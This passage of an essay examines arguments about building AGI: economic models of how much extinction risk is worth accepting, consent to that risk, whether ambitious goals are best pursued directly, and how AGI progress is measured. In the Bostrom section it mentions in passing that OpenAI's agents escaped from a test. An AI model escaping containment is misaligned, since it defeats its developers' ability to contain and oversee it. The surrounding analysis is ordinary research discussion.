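Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

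With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, a risk figure Jones admits is "completely made up", g/δ is 10. The society should then run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 at the start. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster and well-being has a ceiling, so the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so the society should never start under either value of γ.

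Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A successful AI raises growth to 10%, or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
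|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, total future well-being in the model is 325 units without AI and 350 with infinite consumption, because well-being from consumption has a ceiling. The gamble is worth taking only if (1 − δ) × 350 is more than 325, so the risk δ must be below 7.1%. Halving the death rate raises the total from 350 to about 467 and the acceptable risk to 30%. Extra years of life have no ceiling in this model, so they are worth far more than extra wealth.

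Swenson reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. He may not have meant extinction, but if he did, and γ is 2 or 3, the gamble would be foolish for wealth alone and just acceptable if AI also doubled lifespans. For anyone with those preferences, the case for going ahead therefore depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits, and it weakens with every cure that specialised tools can supply.

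Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving later generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations live longer too. In Jones's simple version of this reasoning, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, which doubles total well-being, so a planner who wants the largest total should accept a 50% chance of extinction. One could reasonably take this as a reason to doubt that a planner should maximise total well-being.

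Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting or spending money on the problem. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds economic growth without advanced AI and pauses for safety work, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom makes waiting his main subject. He thinks that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

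(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing.

If safety research is making progress, it may be better to wait. Take a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay removes 2 percentage points of risk. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay costs about 2 points too. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. In general it is

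t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, Bostrom's model recommends launching at once.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much depends on values. These are the best delays when the risk today is 50%:

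| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less each year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same again, and extra years lose value as life gets longer | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether to launch AGI today or wait a generation if safety research is slow, because they value distant years differently. With faster safety research, they all prefer to wait about 7 to 11 years. Measuring the rate of safety progress would therefore help settle the argument more than debating how to value distant years.

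Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly to AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system. This assumes that its builders can contain the system before they deploy it. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that assumption, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

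Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and says he has left future generations for other work. In earlier research, he found that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. Someone who cares about people not yet born could accept all his arithmetic and still support a ban.

He insists that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan as vague support for going faster. That seems likely, since people are more likely to repeat a slogan than its qualifications.

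### Who may accept the risk

A laboratory that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who said no, whereas a heart patient can refuse surgery. Adding up years of life can't replace their permission. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would pass the simple life-expectancy test, because the survivors' 4,200 years exceed the 4,000 that all 100 people would otherwise have had. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a launch, and he goes on to consider how the gains and losses are shared out.

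Jones worries in SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise* that the AI entrepreneurs making the decision may also be unusually willing to gamble. In his second model, with a 20% risk and no gain in lifespan, a developer whose risk aversion (γ) is close to 1 would go ahead, while a public whose γ is 2 would refuse. One signatory of the superintelligence statement adds in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

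Banning AGI also imposes a risk. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and a 75-year-old with cancer might not survive a ten-year delay that healthy people chose. Supporters of a ban can reply that the survivors of a delay can still decide to launch, while extinction is irreversible. This is a good reason to delay, even though some people would die before AGI could help them.

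Consent also cannot mean that every person must agree, because then nobody could build a power station. Societies normally permit dangerous projects through laws that voters can change, with inspectors and compensation for people who are harmed. Casar complains that AI companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

The best evidence of what the public wants comes from the Future of Life Institute's own polling. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. "Not until it is safe" is easy to agree with, much like the "acceptable risk-benefit profile" in the AAAI survey, so the 64% may exaggerate support for a ban. The wording is less likely to explain why only 5% supported the status quo. But even if Americans voted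 for AGI in a referendum, more than nine-tenths of the people who would bear the risk would have had no vote.

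## Whether distant goals are reached by aiming at them

Supporters and opponents of AGI mostly agree that a laboratory is more likely to build it by trying to. McCarthy thought that working on easier substitutes had slowed the field, and people who want a ban direct it at companies with AGI in their mission statements. However, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that aiming at a very ambitious goal can be a bad way to reach it, and they ran an experiment in which aiming at the goal clearly worked badly.

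### Robots rewarded for being different

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used an evolutionary algorithm. Such a program normally scores each candidate solution by how close it comes to the goal, then makes slightly altered copies of the best ones. Novelty search changes only the scoring, favoring candidates that behave unlike earlier ones, whether or not they come nearer the goal.

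One task was to get a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time, with a small neural network steering it. Novelty search goes like this:

1. The program creates a population of 250 simple networks and lets each one steer a robot.
2. It records where each robot is when time runs out. Only this final position counts as the robot's behaviour.
3. It compares the position with the nearest ones reached by other robots in the population, and by an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day.
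4. If the position is different enough, the robot joins the archive, so later robots earn little by stopping in the same place.
5. The networks with the highest novelty scores reproduce, with random changes that sometimes add new connections, and the cycle repeats.
6. The program stops when a robot finishes within five units of the goal.

The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

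ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Lehman and Stanley used the square of the straight-line distance. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, while one that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. The formula doesn't include the goal's position.

For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with the usual kind of score, which rose as the robot finished nearer the goal. They also ran a version that chose parents at random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze.

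| | Score for novelty | Score for nearness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that solved it | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Medium maze: average robots tried | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs that solved it | 39 | 3 | 4 |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal. A robot that drives into one gets a high score, and leaving lowers its score because the way out leads away from the goal. The usual algorithm therefore keeps breeding from stuck robots. Novelty search rewards reaching a dead end only while it is new, and after that a robot has to finish somewhere else to do well.

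The other task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as it could in 15 seconds, using only contact sensors in its feet. When Lehman and Stanley rewarded distance, more than 40% of the runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. When they rewarded novelty, new ways of falling over could bring only limited reward, and 80% of the runs found a rhythmic walk. Over 50 runs of each kind, the robots rewarded for novelty averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 for those rewarded for distance, and the best went 13.7 metres, against 6.8. The novelty results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

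### The car that began as an alien face

Lehman and Stanley explain these results by the idea of a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one possible but need not resemble it. Their companion chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), points out that humans look little like their flatworm ancestors. Scoring flatworms on how human they were would have revealed nothing useful about which ones to keep. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a review of Stanley and Lehman's later book, gives an example from technology. Someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would hardly have started with vacuum tubes, though engineers needed them for the first computers.

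Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A visitor picks the images she likes, the program produces variations, and other visitors can continue from any picture she publishes. According to the University of Central Florida, Stanley once started from another user's alien face, hoping to breed more alien faces, and ended up with a car. This seemed to him to contradict everything he had learned about how people achieve things. Picbreeder's records show that the ancestors of many of its best pictures looked nothing like them. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley then set finished Picbreeder images as targets for the same kind of algorithm, and it could not breed them again effectively.

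That last comparison is a little unfair as a test of aiming at a goal, because Picbreeder's users could stop at any attractive picture, whereas the algorithm had to produce a particular one. Picbreeder would be a good model for AI research if all anyone wanted were interesting machines. But people who want AGI have a particular goal, even if they disagree about exactly what counts as AGI.

The maze experiments don't have this weakness, because both methods had to reach the same spot. But novelty search's success depended partly on the maze being enclosed. In a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls, robots could score as novel just by wandering outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and scoring by nearness succeeded in 2. Research is more like the open maze, because a scientist can write an unlimited number of papers unlike any before them, most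 of which lead to nothing useful.

The designers also gave novelty search some help. They knew that the task was to reach a place, so they defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stopped. When they defined it as the robot's distance from the goal instead, robots equally far away counted as alike wherever they were, and the number of successful runs fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. Someone therefore has to know which differences matter, which is easy in a maze but is much of what AI researchers are trying to find out.

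Novelty search also fails when the goal is far enough away. In the companion chapter, Lehman and Stanley tested it on 360 random mazes of increasing difficulty. It solved significantly more of them than the other methods, but once the shortest route was longer than about 80 squares, hardly any method solved a maze reliably. They conclude that beyond some level of difficulty it may be futile to try for any specific goal from a random starting point. They also caution against inferring that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. Objectives work well for modest goals and for improving existing solutions. In a later experiment by another researcher, novelty alone found a way through the maze fastest, while novelty combined with nearness to the goal found more exact solutions.

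These are small simulations, but *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) has since applied open-ended evolution to AI agents that improve themselves, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) has repeated the Picbreeder experiment with AI models that can interpret images.

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Case Study 2*, apply the argument directly to AI. They think that the objective of human-level AI can mislead even experts, because researchers favour work that seems to bring it closer and journals publish methods that score well. McCarthy would have agreed about the journals. But he blamed goals that were too easy, while Stanley and Lehman think that a hard goal misleads people more. (Both of them later worked at OpenAI.)

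### What difficult goals do to people

Unlike evolutionary algorithms, people may work harder because they have a goal. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham collected the main evidence. Across hundreds of experiments on four continents, people with specific, challenging goals did better than people with easy goals or those told only to do their best. Locke and Latham claim that performance rises steadily with the difficulty of the goal, as long as the person is committed to it, is able to reach it and has no conflicting goals.

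The condition about ability makes this hard to apply to AGI. An experimenter who asks someone to solve more anagrams knows people can solve anagrams. In McCarthy's time, nobody knew whether the available ideas were enough to build human-level AI, and he thought they probably weren't.

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that managers have overprescribed goals and overlooked the side effects. In one experiment it describes, students proofread a paragraph with both grammatical mistakes and obvious factual errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct one kind. In another, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to lie about their results, especially if they had narrowly missed it.

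Their best-known example is the Ford Pinto. Ford's management wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was on sale by 1970. Ford met these targets, but managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when another vehicle hit it. This is a worrying precedent for companies racing to build AGI, which can also meet their target while neglecting whatever it leaves out.

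The most relevant evidence in *Goals Gone Wild* is about learning. On complex tasks, specific and challenging goals can lead to worse results than "do your best", because people intent on a score stop trying other methods. In a simulation of air traffic control, psychologists found that a performance goal interfered with learning the job. Locke and Latham published a critical response to the paper. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and her colleagues repeated that goals, like a strong medicine, can have both good effects and systematic bad ones.

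This research counts against AGI's critics about as much as against its supporters. It concerns *specific* goals, which the critics want more of, and the proofreaders who were given a specific goal closely resemble a field pursuing a benchmark. AGI is a challenging but vague goal, and these experiments hardly tested that combination.

### An airline with an impossible target

*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) examines a situation closer to a laboratory's. A stretch goal is one that people can't reach just by working a little harder, so they have to find a new approach. Advocates usually cite companies that succeeded after setting such goals and leave out those that failed.

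Gary and colleagues had people run a simulated start-up airline, deciding each quarter on aircraft, hiring, fares, advertising and service. If the airline grew faster than it could train staff, service got worse and customers left. In the first study, 134 managers on an executive business course played in teams of two or three. Half the teams had a moderate target of $60 million in total profit after ten simulated years, and half had a stretch target of $315 million. The targets came from earlier trials in which players had simply done their best. Half of those players had reached the moderate target and a tenth the stretch target. In the second study, 59 students played alone, with small cash bonuses for meeting their targets. Everyone had three attempts, and the researchers compared results from the last.

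| Profit in $ millions | Moderate goal | Stretch goal |
|---|---|---|
| Managers: mean | 120 | 144 |
| Managers: median | 112 | 6 |
| Managers: standard deviation | 113 | 219 |
| Students: mean | 149 | 362 |
| Students: median | 138 | 185 |
| Students: standard deviation | 114.5 | 526.6 |

None of the differences in mean or median was statistically significant, but with 39 teams in the final analysis of one study and 59 people in the other, the experiments could easily have missed a real average effect. They do show that stretch goals spread the results out. A few players found a very profitable strategy, while many did badly and some went bankrupt. Among those with stretch goals, only 19% of the managers' teams and 13% of the students reached them or came close. A tenth of the earlier players had got that far with no target.

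The students' commitment explains part of this. Both groups began about equally committed to their targets. By the third attempt, commitment had fallen from 5.39 to 3.99 among those with stretch goals and risen slightly, from 5.75 to 6.12, among the rest. People who had fallen far behind took bigger risks or adopted an easier target. McCarthy thought AI researchers had also adopted an easier target when they redefined their goal.

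Whether a wide spread is bad depends on who bears the losses. Gary and colleagues mention investors in start-ups, who can afford many failures if one company becomes the next Amazon. A society that wants AGI is in a similar position, because it needs only one laboratory to succeed. If ten laboratories each had an independent 13% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Laboratories that use the same methods don't have independent chances, which is a good reason to want some of them to try other methods. The comparison with investors fails if one laboratory's mistake can harm everybody, since a failed start-up loses only its backers' money.

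### What the makers of today's AI were aiming at

AI's history is a better test than airlines or mazes, although it is only one case. The table lists some of the main steps towards today's general models and what the people behind each step wanted at the time.

| Step | What its makers were aiming at | What general models owe to it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips, from the 1990s | Better-looking video games | Cheap hardware for doing many calculations at once |
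| Deep learning for images, 2012 | Labelling photographs more accurately | Evidence that large networks could beat hand-written rules |
| DeepMind's game-playing systems, from 2013 | AGI, with games as a test | Learning by trial and error on a large scale |
| The transformer, 2017 | Better machine translation | The design of the network |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Teaching a machine goals that people can't easily write down | A way to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant |
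| OpenAI's Dota 2 project, from 2016 | AGI, with a video game as a test | Confidence that more computing power would keep helping |
| The GPT models, from 2018 | AGI | The general model itself |

It is fairly clear that many of the parts came from people with other aims, and that the people who assembled them into a general model were mostly trying to build AGI. Counting the rows proves little, though, because someone else could split the steps differently.

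Graphics chips support Stanley and Lehman's argument. In 1995, a committee with a large budget for human-level AI would probably not have spent it on making video game graphics more realistic. The transformer is a slightly weaker example, since its inventors were pursuing a specific, measurable goal, and translation is at least a problem about language. These examples support having many people pursue many different goals, which is closer to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, but they don't support searching for novelty as such.

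McCarthy's side can point to how the parts were later used. Game companies had the chips and translators had the transformer, but having a part wasn't enough to know what to build with it. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Greg Brockman told the host, John Collison, about one decision that depended on the goal of AGI. After OpenAI built its language model GPT-3, it needed a product to keep raising money, and its staff listed about a hundred ideas. A medical product would have meant hiring doctors and selling to hospitals, and Brockman thought it would mean giving up "the G in AGI". OpenAI instead sold access to the model and let customers decide what to use it for. He says the plan "felt totally doomed", and he believes the first paying customer was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

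This is direct pursuit, which means choosing work by how far it advances the final goal. The example doesn't prove that direct pursuit was necessary, because a company that only wanted to sell a writing assistant might have built much the same model a few years later. Brockman also has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and people rarely interview the founders of AGI companies that failed.

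Brockman says that for Dota 2, a complicated team battle game, he first set dates by which OpenAI's program would beat particular players. The program missed the first date, and he concluded that "you cannot set outcome-based milestones". Planning which experiments to run by when, and measuring the results, did work. The researchers started on 16 processor cores and kept doubling the number, and performance doubled each time. Brockman says OpenAI noticed that scale was working, and had not set out to prove that it was the answer.

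In the same project, a useful stepping stone first looked like a mistake. Before a match against the world's best players, a newly trained version of the program began taking damage it could have avoided. The team's semi-professional tester thought it was broken and moved in to kill it, but he lost because the program had learned to bait its opponents. It was still bad at the opening of the game, so the team joined it to an older version that wasn't, and the combination beat the number one player. The team kept the new version because it won, but would have discarded it if they had scored versions on how much they looked like good players.

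### General models against specialists

Even if aiming at generality leads to AGI, it might be a wasteful way to get useful tools. Collison suggested to Brockman that AI often disappoints because it is built to be general, as when speech software has to understand every voice instead of just its owner's. Brockman replied that one model with broad knowledge is a good starting point, and that people can then add whatever is particular to them.

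Mathematics competitions provide one of the clearer comparisons between specialised and general systems. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, scored 35 and read the problems in ordinary English. The problems differed between the two years, and DeepMind had given Gemini worked solutions and some hints for this kind of contest, so part of its success came from specialisation.

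The results from 2026 are more impressive, but most of them compare general models with people or with each other. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, come from unfamiliar games. Such a test favours general systems, because nobody can build a specialist system for a game they haven't seen. The extra software that raised Astra's and Claude Opus 5's scores was also fairly general, since a better memory would help with many other tasks.

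A specialized program is still hard to beat at a task that never changes. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers a wide range of computer jobs that no ordinary program could attempt in full. But a company that fills in the same form ten thousand times a day would do better with a program written for that form, because at Astra's success rate it would have to correct more than 2,700 forms a day. The specialized program also costs less to run. Google DeepMind wants to build AGI, but it built a specialized system, AlphaFold, to predict the shapes of proteins.

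General models have come further in mathematics than even their makers expected. In 2025, Brockman predicted that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, within two to five years. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A result like this makes it hard to argue that laboratories aiming at generality have to sacrifice depth, though a specialised system with the same computing power might have done as well or better.

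On this evidence, general models now match or beat specialised systems where problems vary or require long reasoning, while specialised systems still do better where the task is fixed and people need it done cheaply or almost without error. A better test would compare a general model with the best specialised system on the same tasks and with the same budget, including the cost of building the specialised system. It would also have to include tasks that specialised systems do well, which organisers of AGI tests have little reason to choose.

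### A score that keeps pointing the right way

The airline, the maze and the history of AI suggest that aiming at a distant goal works when people can measure progress towards it along the way. They also have to measure the right thing. In the hard maze, the program scored robots by their exact straight-line distance from the goal, which was misleading because it ignored the walls. If Lehman and Stanley had used the length of the remaining path instead, a robot in a dead end would have scored badly and one on the right path would have scored better with every step. But they would have needed a map of the maze to calculate that score.

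OpenAI didn't know how to reach AGI, but it could measure whether its models were improving. It trained its GPT models to predict the next piece of a text, and in 2020 its researchers reported that the models' errors fell smoothly as they increased computing power, data and model size. Models that predicted text better were also better at translating, writing programs and answering questions, even though predicting text doesn't look much like thinking. The researchers could therefore tell whether a change had helped without first defining AGI.

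The small community around Goertzel and Wang had been pursuing AGI directly for years before that. Its members disagreed about methods and had no common score, and Brooks judged that none of their work came close to engineering. They also had only a tiny fraction of OpenAI's money, so the missing score can't be the whole explanation. But it probably explains part of the funding gap, because investors are more willing to pay for ten times more computing power when they can use a curve to predict what they will get for it.

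A laboratory can't be sure that its score will remain a good guide to its goal. A robot that drives into a dead end makes steady progress until it meets the wall, and for most of the way its record looks just like that of a robot on the right path. Goldfeder and colleagues think the dominant kind of language model is such a dead end. Rising scores are evidence against their view, but even a long rise can't refute it. A laboratory that has spent everything on one path will find it expensive to turn back.

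Historians could test the theory better than the table above does. They would have to take a large sample of AI projects from, say, 1990 to 2015, classify their aims from grant applications written before anyone knew the results, and trace which projects today's general models depend on. The sample would have to include failed projects, or it would repeat the mistake of the stretch-goal enthusiasts.

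With AI agents, researchers could also run a controlled experiment. They could give several hundred teams of agents the same computing budget to improve a small model. Some teams would try to raise its score on a broad set of tasks, others would look for methods unlike any already tried, and the rest would do both. The researchers would then test the models on tasks none of the teams had seen, first after a short time and again after a much longer one. McCarthy's position would be much stronger if the teams with the broad goal were ahead both times. If they led at first, then stalled and fell behind the teams looking for new methods, that would be good evidence that AI research is more like the hard maze.

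## Whether anyone can tell how close AGI is

An estimate of how close AGI is can be wrong about what counts as AGI or about how far away it is. Forecasters who agree on a definition can still differ by decades on the date, and two people who both predict 2028 may be expecting quite different machines.

### Three scales

*Levels of AGI*, the 2023 proposal by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with several levels. It grades systems by how well they perform and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general.

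| Level | Standard | Narrow example, 2023 | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
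| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so the scale compares a machine's translations with those of people who can translate. A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues didn't settle which tasks to count. If "most" means more than half, a system that beats 99% of skilled people at 60% of tasks and performs very badly at the rest counts as a Virtuoso AGI, even though few employers could trust it with a whole job.

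In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
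| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores predate GPT-6 Astra. The table is more useful than the total because it shows what was missing. GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories at all, and a person with that disability would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics. Adding up the scores treats this as a loss of 10 points, while multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, so a score of 57% doesn't mean GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI.

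The third scale measures how long a task an AI system can handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, collects software tasks and estimates how long each takes a human expert. It runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

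p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures make b about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about half a minute. The length of task it can do therefore depends on how often it may fail. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result quickly, but not for a company that intends to leave the model unsupervised.

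For the strongest current models, even the first figure is hard to obtain. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated an expanded set of tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

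When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and software, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. But equal multiples on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

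No one knows which horizon would count as AGI, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when AI would automate programming, but they called it a huge weakness that they couldn't say what horizon this required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. High scores on tidy tasks are also weak evidence of how well a model would do an ordinary job. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

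### "AGI is not a milestone"

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI will have no clear turning point like the first atomic bomb test. That test unmistakably worked, and it changed the balance of power at once. If people define AGI by what a system can do, they will learn little about its effects from its arrival, because businesses may need decades to reorganise around a new technology. They could instead define it by its effects on the economy, but then they would recognise it only in retrospect. Either way, an announcement that AGI has arrived gives a government or company no particular reason to act that day.

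The best reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt their systems. If a system can do AI research, its makers can use it immediately, and it may help them build a better one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, won't begin at an exact moment. He still thinks it useful to talk about the point at which it has clearly started, with humans less and less involved and progress speeding up.

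The reply succeeds only if the feedback is strong, and the forecasters of November 2026 disagree mainly about how strong it is. The reply also concedes a lot, because the threshold that matters on this view is automated AI research, which a system could reach while being useless at plumbing, nursing or even video editing. Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about AGI even if everyone ought to watch for another milestone.

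### Sixty years of dates

AI's founders were confident about dates. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

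An archive of failures can't show how often forecasters fail, because it leaves out the ones who were right. It also makes some forecasts look worse than they were. The mathematician I. J. Good said in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That left a substantial chance that it wouldn't be, so he wasn't proved wrong in 2000 the way Simon was in 1985.

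*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a more systematic 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and predictions whose dates hadn't yet passed looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. People may choose a date about twenty years away because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon.

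Their study is good evidence that expertise did not help people predict the date of human-level AI before 2012. It can't show whether forecasters do better now that they have a series of systems whose results they can measure and extrapolate, which Simon did not have.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys avoid relying on a few famous names. The largest, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), questioned 2,778 AI researchers and reused almost all the questions from 2016 and 2022. It asked about two outcomes:

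- **High-level machine intelligence**: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour**: for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year by which the combined forecast reached 50% | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

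The first forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about one year, after the release of ChatGPT. Even stranger, the researchers put the second outcome 69 years after the first. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of everything a nurse or judge does, and "task" of something smaller.

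The forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance after fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, and their answers led to later dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If someone answers 5%, 10% and 30%, for example, the analyst has to use the fitted curve to estimate when the chance will reach 50%.

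Some of the movement between rounds may also come from different people responding. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that only 45 of the 740 respondents in the 2022 round had also answered in 2016, and that the 2022 response rate was 17%. The AAAI survey doesn't help here because its best-known question on AGI was about methods, not dates.

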